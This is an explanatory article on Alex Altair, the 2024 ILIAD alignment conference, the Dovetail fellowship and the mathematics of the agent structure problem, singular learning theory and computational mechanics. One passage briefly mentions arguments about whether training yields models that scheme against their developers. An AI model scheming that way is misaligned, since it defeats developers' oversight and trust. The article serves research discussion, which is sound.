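# Alex Altair and the 2024 ILIAD conference on theoretical AI alignment

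## The 2024 conference and what is known of Altair's part in it

ILIAD was a conference on mathematical approaches to AI alignment that ran from 28 August to 3 September 2024 at Lighthaven, an events venue in Berkeley, California. Alex Altair is an independent researcher in agent foundations, which had its own track at the conference. In September 2024 he began recruiting for what became a small research group, now called Dovetail.

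AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the aims their makers and users intend. Most work on it is now experimental. Researchers train models, test how they behave and look at what goes on inside them. ILIAD's organisers write in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) that this work is slanted toward near-term concerns, partly for good reason, since capable models now exist to experiment on. A smaller group works with definitions and proofs, hoping for conclusions that will also hold for systems nobody has built yet.

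Agent foundations belongs to this second kind of work. It is the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, believe, decide and cooperate. An agent is, loosely, anything that acts in pursuit of goals. The field borrows from decision theory, game theory, logic, economics and the theory of how beliefs should change with evidence. It has no settled methods or list of problems, and Altair calls it "pre-paradigmatic" in *About this wiki*. His group pursues it anyway because, according to *Our research agenda*, the case for existential risk from AI still rests on conceptual arguments. The group believes these arguments but finds them too imprecise to give much guidance on how to proceed safely, so it wants to turn them into mathematics.

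According to Dovetail's *Contributors* page, Altair dropped out of college twice and was later a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the early work on alignment took place, and a scholar in MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. His main question is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one inside. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025), he wrote that after three years of research he did not yet have a result, and that he was teaching himself the graduate mathematics curriculum.

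### The conference

The organisers, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel among them, announced ILIAD on 5 June 2024 and took applications until the end of the month. Tickets were free, and people who needed help with travel and lodging could ask for it. *Announcing ILIAD* (2024) describes a five-day event for more than 100 people, although the dates it gives span seven days. About 120 people came, and many more had applied than the organisers could take. Nobody has explained whether the capitals in the name stand for anything. A reader who asked got a series of joke expansions, beginning with "I Love Interesting Alignment Donferences".

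ILIAD was an unconference, a meeting at which participants propose and lead sessions themselves. It also had organised sessions, and by June the organisers had settled on five workshop tracks. Attendees could follow any number of tracks, or none.

Jesse Hoogland led the track on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Paul Riechers led the track on computational mechanics, a framework for finding the smallest set of states that predicts a process as well as possible. James Crutchfield, who pioneered the framework, was due to speak. Tom Everitt led the track on causal incentives, which used causal models to understand agents and their incentives. Daniel Hermann led agent foundations. John Wentworth led the last track, "How It All Fits Together", which covered the field's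 history and direction.

These subjects developed separately and use different mathematics, and the organisers called their theme "ecumenical". The organisers said their goal was to find the "True Names" of alignment. The phrase comes from fantasy fiction, and alignment theorists use it for a mathematical definition so exact that it still captures the intended idea when a powerful system optimises hard against it.

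### Was Altair there?

Nobody appears to have said publicly that Altair attended the 2024 conference. No speaker list, attendee list or recording that has come to light shows him there, nor does any post by him. The organisers published a schedule, which could settle whether he led a session.

Altair's absence from the June speaker list is very weak evidence that he stayed away. Almost three months before the event, the organisers named eleven people as "currently confirmed": Crutchfield, Everitt, Hoogland, Riechers, Wentworth, Lucius Bushnaq, Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy, Daniel Murfet, Fernando Rosas and Adam Shai. Hermann, who was leading the agent foundations track, is not on the list, so the organisers could easily have left out an independent researcher who might have offered a session after he arrived. Eleven is also less than a tenth of the number of people who came.

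There is weak evidence that Altair attended. He is based in the San Francisco Bay Area, near the venue. In early 2025 he wrote that he kept getting invited to conferences and workshops and seemed to "pass" there as a researcher, but he named no event.

His fellows' reading is slightly better evidence. Over the following months they worked together through Wentworth's posts on natural latents (a theory of which summaries of the world different minds should share), a paper on factored space models, which develops an idea of Garrabrant's, and a textbook of singular learning theory. So the group was studying the work of people on ILIAD's speaker list soon after the conference. The field is so small that they would probably have done so anyway, and we cannot tell from a reading list who attended.

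### The fellowship that became Dovetail

Altair advertised a paid research fellowship in agent foundations in September 2024. By his own account, its origins predate the conference. He had already led a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme that puts newcomers into research teams, to find out whether he should be leading other people's work, and the fellowship was the second round of that experiment. The camp project had spent most of its three months getting people up to speed. This time he would pay the participants, choose applicants with a stronger interest in the subject, and keep open the option of extending their stay. While he waited for the funding he had applied for, he was paying one future fellow with his own money. Conversations at ILIAD could still have helped, if he was there, but the plan makes sense without them.

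The money came from a $60,000 grant by the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future. Fourteen people applied. Altair interviewed four and accepted three, and a fourth fellow continued from the camp project. Some of those he turned down knew too little mathematics for the work, and others knew so much that he thought he couldn't help them.

The fellows earned $25 an hour. By mid-February 2025, their pay had totaled about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of research. That was less than he had budgeted, and he used the remainder to extend the three-month fellowship by four months. He spent smaller sums on illustrations, copy-editing and a website. He also tried to hire contractors to write two theorems about control systems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, but gave up when it looked far too expensive for what it would deliver.

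The name Dovetail came after the fellowship began, so no group called Dovetail existed when ILIAD 2024 took place. Altair wanted a research agenda to define the group and preferred not to be its visible focus. Besides him, Dovetail lists four contributors. Alfred Harwood has a doctorate in physics and became interested in agent foundations through AI Safety Camp in January 2024. Dalcy Ku was an undergraduate at Harvard, José Pedro Faustino was an undergraduate at the University of São Paulo, and Daniel C was a master's student in applied mathematics at Imperial College London.

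Larger funding followed in 2025 from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that pays for ambitious research. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* (Dovetail, 2025) invited applications until 15 September for ten-week posts paid at a full-time rate of £36,000, some of which would be extended to a full year. Harwood and Altair now led the group together and planned to have four to six others in it.

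The two leaders planned to keep the work purely mathematical. They wanted theorems that would apply to machine learning systems, but planned no experiments on them. They listed singular learning theory and computational mechanics as subjects that interested them but that they knew less well, which suggests that Dovetail's work was some distance from the ILIAD tracks on those subjects.

### Nine papers and none

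The ILIAD organisers tried out a journal alongside the conference. In April 2025 they released nine workshop papers as the first issue of the *Proceedings of ILIAD*. By their count this was more than eight months after the conference, a delay they called "silly". They had randomly assigned each submitter two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Keeping a consistent standard was harder than they expected, and the work was a burden because it was nobody's first priority. They had worried about getting enough submissions, but enough came, and they judged the overall quality good.

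The organisers justified carrying on by arguing that academic publishing has no suitable venue for conceptual, mathematically abstract and long-term work on alignment. Much of this work appears on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, or stays in private discussion. Some academics find alignment research sloppy and uninformed by earlier literature, while some alignment researchers find academia slow, incremental and too focused on credentials. The organisers saw substantial truth in many of these complaints.

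For the second issue, they aimed to finish reviews within two months and pay about $200 for each useful review. They also planned to print a reviewer's abstract beside the authors' own. This would be the abstract the reviewer would have liked to read before starting the paper.

Altair agrees with them that the safety researchers around LessWrong put unusually few of their results where academics would look, and he calls this "mostly an error". But he thinks his own fellows hadn't published because they had no results yet, not because they lacked a venue.

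He gave several reasons for that. He argued that most short programmes that produce papers centre on experiments. A team can form a hypothesis, train a small model and report the result within three months, even if it was not the one they expected. Others have a leader, such as a professor with a laboratory, with enough existing research to hand out smaller projects. He thought agent foundations had neither advantage, and that useful progress in it seemed to take longer than three months. He also partly blamed his own level of skill, since he could think of people who had produced similar results in that time. He said someone else might have turned what the fellows had into papers, but he thought reading them would mostly waste people's time. He conceded that aiming harder at papers might produce more results.

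The fellows wrote eight posts, of which four explained existing research, two contained small original results and two were opinion. A journal might have published some of these, though it could not have supplied the missing theorems. When a reader asked what the *Proceedings* would consider, the organisers replied that review papers were welcome and that they would love one comparing the many definitions of "agent". They cared whether at least a few researchers would find a paper significantly more useful than what already existed. A good explanatory post could meet that standard, so Altair may have had more publishable material than he thought.

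It is not known whether Altair or any of his fellows wrote one of the nine papers in the first issue. The fellowship almost certainly produced none of them, because it began after the conference and still had no papers when he reported on it. Given what he said about his results, Altair probably didn't contribute an original theorem, though he may have written an expository paper. The organisers kept to their larger plan, and Gietelink Oldenziel's list of posts includes one from March 2026 titled "An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon".

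### Later meetings

ILIAD's *Announcing ILIAD2* (2025) scheduled a second conference, ODYSSEY, for 25–29 August 2025, again as a free unconference at Lighthaven. The third, AENEID, was scheduled for 3–7 August 2026, and ILIAD's 2026 announcement gave an expected attendance of 150 to 200. By then the topics also included debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that can do more than their supervisors. The organisation behind the series, now called Iliad, also planned month-long introductions to technical alignment in London for 2026, which could lead to a research fellowship with a mentor.

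Altair's part in the later editions is as uncertain as his part in the first. The conference website listed fourteen confirmed attendees for ODYSSEY, according to a copy made in March 2026 in the Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*. Altair was not on the list, but more than 100 people were expected.

The meetings closest to his work were smaller and took place elsewhere. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* (2025) invited 30 to 40 people to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for 3–7 March 2025. Possible topics included embedded agency (reasoning by agents that are part of the world they reason about) and multi-level world models. Iliad (2025) announced the next meeting, the third in the series, for 2–6 March 2026, with about 35 people. Neither announcement listed participants.

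## Altair's question: does agent-like behaviour require agent-like structure?

At the time of ILIAD, Altair's main question was whether a system that behaves like an agent must also work like one inside, which is known as the agent structure problem. A thing behaves like an agent if its presence steers the world toward particular outcomes, and the behaviour is more striking when the target is narrow and the circumstances vary. Altair's working guess is that an agent's structure has three parts: a world model that starts out uninformed and is updated with observations, a planning module that generates possible actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of the agent's values that is used to choose among those results.

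Dovetail makes a version of a simple argument that agent-like behaviour requires at least a world model. A system that succeeds in many different environments has to use what it observes to work out which one it is in, and then choose its actions accordingly. But very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and some of them look nothing like agents.

### From Garrabrant to Wentworth

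Scott Garrabrant asked in August 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* lists no earlier post on the subject. He thought the question was badly specified and mostly doubted that anyone could define its terms in a way that made the answer a useful yes. It is easy to get a trivial yes by defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce.

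In 2021 John Wentworth proposed a research programme on selection theorems, results showing that systems selected for some criterion will have a certain property. Training a neural network is one such selection, because it keeps the parameter settings that score well. A year later Thomas Kwa offered a prize for one selection theorem, and Wentworth explained what he would accept as a solution in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). The theorem would show that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. This probability would approach 1 as systems become larger or more powerful.

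Wentworth wanted the two parts to be separate modules. The search process would take in a problem and return a plan, exchanging almost no other information with the rest of the system. He gave no credit for proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had a model. He also ruled out settings where the system can see the whole state of its environment, since the everyday world isn't like that.

ILIAD had announced Garrabrant and Wentworth as speakers. That connects Altair's problem to the conference's subject matter, but it doesn't show that he discussed the problem with either of them there.

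### The 2024 formalisation

Altair's AI Safety Camp team worked on the problem in early 2024 but ran out of time before finding a theorem. On 29 April, four months before the conference, Altair instead set out what he called a "loose formalism" in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024).

The setup has two parts, a policy and an environment, which take turns. The environment emits one bit, the observation. The policy updates its memory and emits one bit, the action, and the environment changes state in response. From outside, a policy is a rule that gives an action for each history of observations. Altair also wants to define policies by their internal workings, because otherwise there would be no structure to ask about.

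ENV is the class of environments the policy might face, and POL is the class of policies. ENV has to be varied. If it contained only mazes without loops, a policy that followed the left-hand wall would solve them all, and nobody would call that policy an agent.

Altair then imagines running every policy π in every environment for t steps and giving each policy a single score, perf(π, t). He discards policies that score below some threshold r or whose description is longer than n bits. Only 2^t different sequences of actions are possible in t steps, so there is a best achievable score, and raising r indefinitely would eventually eliminate every policy. He therefore bases the threshold on δ, the gap between a policy's score and the ideal one.

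The last ingredient is struct(π), a number from 0 to 1 for how agent-like the policy is inside. An ideal agent gets 1 and a lookup table perhaps 0. The theorem he would like is that every policy that survives the filter satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

for some known function ε. Given the size of a machine learning model, how long it ran and how well it did, one could then calculate the least agent structure it must have. If ε always equals 1, the inequality is true but useless, since struct is never negative. Altair hopes that ε falls to 0 as the running time grows and performance approaches the ideal. (In the post δ goes to infinity in this limit. That looks like a slip, since δ is the gap that should close.)

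| Part of the formalism | Status in April 2024 |
|---|---|
| Exchange of observations and actions | Defined |
| ENV and POL | General form defined, membership open |
| perf | A real number; expected utility is the leading candidate |
| struct | A number from 0 to 1, with no method for calculating it |
| ε falling to 0 | A hope, not yet a conjecture |
| Theorems | None |

Altair wouldn't call the idea a conjecture because a conjecture has to be definite enough to be true or false. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* uses the term "pre-formal conjecture". Altair thought some version was probably true, but he allowed that a family of policies might perform perfectly without any agent structure. He also listed the possibility that agent structure is formally undecidable, which would mean that no general procedure could tell which systems have it.

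### The lookup table

The limit on length is meant to address one counterexample, a lookup table. Suppose a policy has received 20 one-bit observations and must now choose a one-bit action. There are 2^20 possible histories, so a table with an action for each takes 1,048,576 bits, or about 131 kilobytes. The table can reproduce the choices of any policy, including a perfect agent, without modelling or planning, so no test of performance on those histories could distinguish it from the agent.

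But the table doubles in size with each additional observation. At 40 observations it needs about 1.1 trillion bits, and at 300 it has more entries than the observable universe has atoms. If the right action is 1 whenever more than half the observations were 1s, a program for that fits on one line and hardly grows with the length of the history. A limit of 10,000 bits would allow the program but exclude the table, even at 20 observations.

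Most tables have no such shortcut, because there are far fewer short programs than tables. Fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. So if a short policy does well over long histories, there must be some pattern in the right actions, and the policy must use it. Altair's idea is that "the structure of the compression becomes the structure of the shorter policy".

This is a good argument against tables, but it does not show that the short program is an agent. Neither the majority rule nor the wall-follower has a planner or values, yet the wall-follower is short and solves loop-free mazes of any size. Altair still needs to show that no short program of this simpler kind performs as well as the agents once the environments are varied enough, which is most of the problem.

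Alfred Harwood worked out the part about tables during Altair's fellowship. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), he asked how small a table could be inside a sealed box that seems to compute some function, if the table stored its entries in the most efficient code possible. For a hundred inputs and a hundred outputs, each a billion bits long, the plain table takes at least 200 billion bits. If all the entries are different, his formula gives a minimum of about 1,530 bits for the coded table, not counting the program that decodes and searches it. If the box answers correctly and its whole program is shorter than that, it can't be a lookup table.

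Harwood called this a "very weak" selection theorem. A reader objected that tables and computations lie on a spectrum, since a program might do a little arithmetic on the input and then look up the answer. Harwood accepted that hybrids exist, but thought their arithmetic still captured something real about the function. He is right, but hybrids make struct harder to define, because nearly every practical program is one.

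Garrabrant had a different answer to the lookup table. Something has to fill in its million correct entries, and perhaps only an agent could do it, so he was willing to count agent-like architecture anywhere in a system's causal history. This preserves the claim but makes it less useful for safety work, where people usually want to know what is inside the system they are studying.

### What a proof would be good for

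Dovetail is betting that safe and dangerous AI systems differ mainly in general features of their architecture, such as how strongly they optimise, whether they optimise only within a limited domain, and how close they come to an ideal agent. It is also betting that researchers can identify these features mathematically and that the conclusions will apply to the systems people build. This work is separate from formal verification, in which engineers prove that a particular piece of software meets its specification.

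The agent structure problem fits this plan because developers already measure performance. If good performance implied a minimum of agent structure, they could estimate how agentic a model was without understanding its internals. Altair also wants to make existing arguments about risk more rigorous. Some researchers informally compare how many scheming and non-scheming models would score well, then argue that training is likely, or unlikely, to produce a model that schemes against its developers. A theorem about POL would replace these comparisons with an actual count.

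A proof might also settle what the word "agent" should mean. Altair compares this to how Claude Shannon convinced people that his measure of information was the right one by deriving it from a few intuitive axioms. If every system that met a natural standard of performance had to have one particular structure, there would be a strong case for defining "agent" by that structure.

Altair says a disproof would be equally exciting. Dovetail argues that it would mean systems can perform reliably across many environments without being agents, and that such systems would be less dangerous. But lacking an agent's structure doesn't by itself make a system less dangerous, since a lookup table that reproduces a dangerous agent's actions is just as dangerous on every history it covers. Structure matters for untested cases, as Harwood argued in reply to a sceptical reader. Two systems can match on every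 test and still behave differently on new inputs, and knowing how each one works helps predict what it will do.

### Measuring structure

Struct is probably the hardest part of the formalism to fill in. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint described an agent that first models the world and then plans, and showed how to restructure it. The new version starts with some plan and keeps adjusting it against samples of possible world models, without storing a best model or probabilities over models. Flint argued that it should eventually arrive at the same plan, but someone who searched the computer's memory would never find the agent's overall picture of the world.

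Altair's filter limits the length of a policy, so it may not exclude Flint's scrambled agent, which need not be long but generally needs extra computation. Flint suggested proving that the most computationally efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate, which looks like a promising amendment. A limit on running time might remove the scrambled agents, just as a limit on length removes the lookup tables.

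He gave another example that suggests the same conclusion. Each day a computer sends out simple robots, choosing designs like those that did best the day before. The system improves over time, but its world model and its planning are hard to locate. Its designers then speed it up by training a predictor of how each robot design will perform and searching for designs with good predictions. This makes the world model (the predictor) and the planning (the search) easy to identify. Flint still doubted that every natural process that turns information into action would end up organised like this.

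The choice of environments matters just as much. If they are too simple, wall-followers do well. If they are completely arbitrary, there may be no regularities to learn, and the claim fails for reasons that have little to do with the real world. Wentworth therefore required a disproof to cover every plausible framework, though a proof needs only one. Averaging performance over an infinite class of environments also requires unequal weights, which Altair would start by basing on the length of each environment's description.

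Altair had no result after three years, which is not very surprising given how much was undefined. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, he counted the lack of a result and his trouble following four fellows' projects at once as evidence against his own mathematical ability. He leaned slightly toward leading research and doing less of it himself.

### Results since 2025

Altair now has a theorem. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), Harwood, Faustino and Altair asked how much an observer learns about an environment by finding out which policy is best in it. The environment has n states, and the policy chooses one of m actions in each, so there are m^n possible policies. At first, the observer treats every way that actions could lead from one state to another as equally likely.

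The proof uses a symmetry between policies. If one policy is best in an environment, swapping the effects of the actions where it differs from a second policy makes the second policy best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties are rare enough to ignore. With n states and m actions, learning which policy is best cuts the possibilities by a factor of m^n, which gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits, although specifying the environment completely takes 360 independent probabilities. The result holds for any reward that differs between at least two states, and for the usual ways of adding up rewards over time.

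Harwood and colleagues don't say what form this information takes inside the agent. A table of the best action in each state is also n log₂ m bits long and carries just as much information about the environment as an agent with the same policy. The theorem would earn no credit under Wentworth's rules, for this reason and because the policy sees the whole state. The paper's proposed extensions include policies with memory, partly hidden environments and policies that come within δ of the best score. The last would bring the work closer to the bound Altair wanted in 2024.

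Other recent theorems also cover only the world model, not the planning module or the values. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, showed how to extract an approximate model of the environment from the choices of a sufficiently general and capable agent. Cifuentes (2026), a Dovetail fellow, extended this in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment.

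*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to internal structure and presents its results as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense. Nayebi treats an agent's memory as a summary of its history and tests the agent with bets on what it will observe next. If the memory doesn't distinguish two histories that clearly favour opposite bets, the agent must do badly on at least one of them. An agent that performs well on average must therefore keep such histories apart in memory, but only where the tests depend on the difference. Nayebi also derives a kind of modularity, but it means only that the memory preserves the distinctions needed for each group of tasks, which is much weaker than having Wentworth's separate modules. A lookup table indexed by the full history keeps every history distinct, so it meets Nayebi's condition just as an agent does.

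## Singular learning theory and computational mechanics beside Altair's approach

Altair's 2024 formalism had a place for a measure of internal structure but no way to calculate one. Two other tracks at ILIAD covered theories that already measure something inside a system. Singular learning theory measures how complex a trained model is, and computational mechanics describes the information a good predictor must store, but neither defines an agent.

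### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is an attempt to explain why large neural networks do well on data they haven't seen. Classical statistics predicts that extra parameters make a model fit the noise in its training data, so a network with a billion of them should do badly on new data. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a 2025 talk, Jesse Hoogland attributed this discrepancy to degeneracy. A network is degenerate when some changes to its parameters have no effect on its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For example, a "dead" neuron outputs zero for every input, so changing the weights that the next layer applies to its output doesn't change the loss.

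Watanabe's theory treats learning as Bayesian. The learner starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings and moves probability toward the ones that fit the data. After n examples, the free energy F of a region of settings is the negative logarithm of the weight the region has ended up with, so the learner favours regions where F is low. For large n,

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

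Here L is the average loss per example at the best setting in the region, λ is the learning coefficient, and the multiplicity m is a whole number that contributes a small correction. The logarithms are natural, so the units are nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The formula omits terms that stay bounded as n grows.

The learning coefficient, λ, describes the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best. As the tolerance shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to the tolerance raised to the power λ. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings are nearly as good as the best one.

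Suppose two models each have two parameters, w₁ and w₂, which range from −1 to 1. In the first model, the loss exceeds its minimum by w₁² + w₂², so only one setting is best. In the second, the loss exceeds its minimum by w₁²w₂², which is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form a cross. The settings with a loss within 0.0001 of the minimum fill a disc with an area of about 0.0003 in the first model. In the second, they fill an area of about 0.22, which is about 700 times as large.

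| Excess loss | Best settings | λ | m | Complexity terms at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | One point | 1 | 1 | 13.8 nats |
| w₁²w₂² | A cross | 1/2 | 2 | 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3 nats |

If both models have the same minimum loss, the second has 9.5 nats less free energy, so the learner favours it by about 14,000 to 1, ignoring the bounded terms. But the formula multiplies the loss by n, so the learner favours the first model if its minimum loss is lower by 0.00001 nats per example. This is why a Bayesian learner can start with a simple solution and then, as the data accumulate, abruptly switch to a more accurate one that takes up less volume. Hoogland compares the switch to a phase transition in physics.

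Altair's limit on program length has a similar purpose, and Hoogland himself likens the learning coefficient to the length of the program that a network has learned. They are still different quantities. Program length is the number of bits in one description, while the learning coefficient depends on how an architecture turns parameters into behaviour, and it needn't be a whole number. Altair's limit is also absolute, whereas a Bayesian learner will accept more complexity if the loss falls far enough. (Even the letter n changes meaning, from bits in Altair's formalism to training examples in Watanabe's.)

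Two networks with the same architecture take up the same disk space, even if one has memorised its training data and the other has learned a rule. If Altair's n is the file size, it is the same for both. The learning coefficient might be higher for the network that memorised, because memorising many unrelated answers should constrain more of the parameters than following one rule does. The learning coefficient therefore looks like a good candidate to replace n.

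The learning coefficient would not replace struct, the measure Altair still needs of how agent-like a policy's internal structure is. A network that follows the left-hand wall of a maze could have a very low learning coefficient and no planner. To get a theorem about agents from singular learning theory, someone would have to show that among networks that perform well in varied environments, the ones with a world model and a planner have the lowest free energy.

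Dalcy Ku, one of Dovetail's contributors, has made the most direct argument for a connection. In a note accompanying *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time*, Ku observed that many selection theorems represent the agent as a single point that receives information and outputs a decision. Such theorems can't conclude anything about the agent's internal structure because they define the agent without any. Singular learning theory starts with a function that has parameters, and its conclusions are about those parameters. Ku advised putting more structure into the definition of the agent at the start.

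One reply to Ku proposed using programs as that structure, with one program chosen as the ideal agent and any other policy measured by the length of the instructions that would turn the ideal agent into it. Very few short programs act like the ideal agent, so a slightly longer policy that does so is probably an edited copy of it. This is close to a definition of struct. But some quite different program of similar length might act the same way, and Altair's approach already had this gap.

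Real training isn't Bayesian, either. It adjusts one setting of the parameters step by step, and nobody has shown in general that it ends up where a Bayesian learner would. Hoogland accepts this and plans to derive predictions for the ideal learner, then check them on networks trained in the usual way. In *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, Vaintrob accepts the theory as a model of Bayesian learning but thinks people credit it with too much. He says researchers run interesting experiments on networks and measure quantities like those of thermodynamics, then assume that the theory's account of degenerate solutions explains what they found. He compares the theory to the harmonic oscillator in physics, which describes many systems in a limit that real systems don't always reach.

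Hoogland also differs from Altair in starting from training data. He argues that the data determines a model's structure and that this structure determines how the model behaves once deployed, so he thinks alignment mostly comes down to choosing the data. Altair's formalism contains no training data, so it doesn't matter how a policy came to exist. Hoogland founded the research organisation Timaeus with Daniel Murfet, another of ILIAD's announced speakers, and Labenz discussed its work with them both in *Embryology of AI*.

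In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair calls the textbook his group read together "the grey SLT book", the usual nickname for Watanabe's *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009). His 2026 theorem with Harwood and Faustino doesn't use singular learning theory.

### Computational mechanics

Computational mechanics studies how little of the past an observer must remember to predict a stream of observations as well as possible. It groups together histories that give the same probabilities for everything that could come next, so an observer who knows the current group can forget everything else about the past. These groups are called causal states, although they concern prediction, not causation.

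*What is computational mechanics* explains this with a process that emits 0s and 1s but never two 0s in a row. After a 1, it emits either symbol, say with equal probability. The next symbol depends only on the last one, so there are two predictive states. The process is in the state that follows a 1 two thirds of the time, and remembering the current state takes 0.92 bits on average. A machine that also tracked whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even would predict just as well, but would have three states and need 1.53 bits. The two-state machine is the smallest that predicts as well as possible, and each process provably has only one such machine.

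When the process has hidden states that its output doesn't reveal, the observer can only hold a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the output so far. After each symbol, the observer raises the probability of the hidden states likely to have produced it, accounts for the process's possible move to a new hidden state, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

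The Mess3 process has three hidden states. A belief about it consists of three probabilities, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle with one corner for each state. The points for all possible histories form a fractal, and there are infinitely many of them, so perfect prediction takes unlimited memory. The explainer suggests merging beliefs whose predictions differ by less than some tolerance. This tolerance resembles δ in Altair's formalism, since both allow a smaller system in exchange for slightly worse performance.

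In 2024 Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues, including the ILIAD organiser Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, looked for this fractal inside a neural network. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the next symbol of Mess3, giving it only the symbols. They then recorded its internal activity on many sequences and fitted a linear map from that activity to the beliefs an ideal observer would have had. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. They published the result as *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

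Mess3 alone can't show that a network represents more than it needs to predict the next symbol. The explainer proves that in Mess3, different beliefs always give different probabilities for the next symbol, so a network must distinguish between beliefs to predict that symbol well. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. The transformer represented the beliefs for this process too, although the information was spread over several layers.

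In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues explained some of the ways the network falls short of the ideal, in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. An ideal observer updates its belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism processes the earlier symbols in parallel, so its first layer can only approximate that update. Piotrowski and colleagues predicted the resulting distorted shapes mathematically and found them in trained networks, where later layers brought the representation closer to the ideal.

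These experiments found more structure than the theory requires. An optimal predictor only has to distinguish histories that predict different futures, which a lookup table could also do. The definition of a predictive state doesn't require a network to represent its beliefs so that a linear map recovers the triangle. The result is evidence about internal structure, which Altair's theorems don't yet provide, although it comes from small networks and artificial data.

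But belief states are at most a world model, and the transformer trained on Mess3 doesn't need the other parts of an agent's structure. Its predictions don't affect which symbol comes next, so it has nothing to plan, and it doesn't need to prefer one symbol to another. Beliefs also don't imply any particular goal, since a farmer drying hay and a farmer hoping for rain can use the same forecast.

Computational mechanics uses an extension called the ε-transducer to include an agent's actions. It describes how one stream of symbols turns into another, such as observations into actions. A reply to Ku's *Thoughtdump on why I'm interested in computational mechanics* called transducers the most promising approach to agent foundations, though still underdeveloped. The reply also warned that finding the exact predictive states is probably intractable for realistic data. Ku had hoped to run the 2024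 experiment in reverse, by finding fractals in a network's activity and working out which process in the environment they correspond to.

Ku's note was online by May 2024, so the interest predates both ILIAD and the fellowship. Dovetail's own work on the subject came much later, when Léo Cymbalista, a physics undergraduate who became a Dovetail fellow in November 2025, spent his fellowship writing an explainer of computational mechanics. That explainer is almost certainly the one quoted here for its examples. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* listed an introductory talk by him for 31 January 2026. He hoped to ask next when one of two interacting processes can be said to model the other, which would be a step toward finding world models in agents. None of this shows that Altair's group worked with Shai or Riechers.

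### The dispute over experiments

Unlike Altair, Hoogland and Shai test their ideas on trained networks. Altair (2025) wrote in *Agent foundations* that it was "hard to even think of how experiments would be relevant" to his work. He compared the question of experiments to asking why he hadn't soldered up a prototype. He reads mathematics books, paces around thinking, and tries to formulate and prove theorems.

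One of his reasons was that the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and making one to study would be too dangerous. He didn't think existing models displayed the phenomenon. He also believed that decades of dealing with agents had already given him enough data, and that he lacked understanding instead. Chemistry, by contrast, can't be worked out just by thinking, because everyday experience is compatible with far too many theories of matter. His favourite comparison was the theory of computation, since he doubted that Alan Turing had needed any experiments for his 1936 paper.

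An anonymous commenter who claimed no connection with AI safety replied to the post that for every mathematical model that captures something real, a great many similar ones don't, and only testing against evidence separates them. The commenter argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. The commenter also pointed out that researchers can already study humans and current AI models, which are both partly agent-like, and that the models are cheap to run. The commenter saw little reason to trust a theory that explains nothing about either when it is applied to the first dangerous system, which may well be just as messy.

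A commenter called aysja replied that many basic scientific concepts began as theory, including Einstein's relativity, Turing machines and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material was an aperiodic crystal. Most experiments fail too, and aysja thought the few great theoretical successes justified many failures. The critic responded that those ideas succeeded because scientists went on to test them. This is true of relativity and Schrödinger's crystal, but less convincing for Turing machines, whose central theorems don't depend on any measurement. Experience did show that they were worth caring about, though.

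Altair had written that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two readers pointed out that Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics and that his practical work came afterwards. Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version. The correction weakens his example of theory done for a practical purpose, though the theory was still useful. The critic's case also weakened somewhat. The critic had quoted an old argument by Richard Ngo that intelligence may be less like planetary motion than like whatever makes people happy or companies succeed. Ngo then commented that he had changed his mind, and that researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

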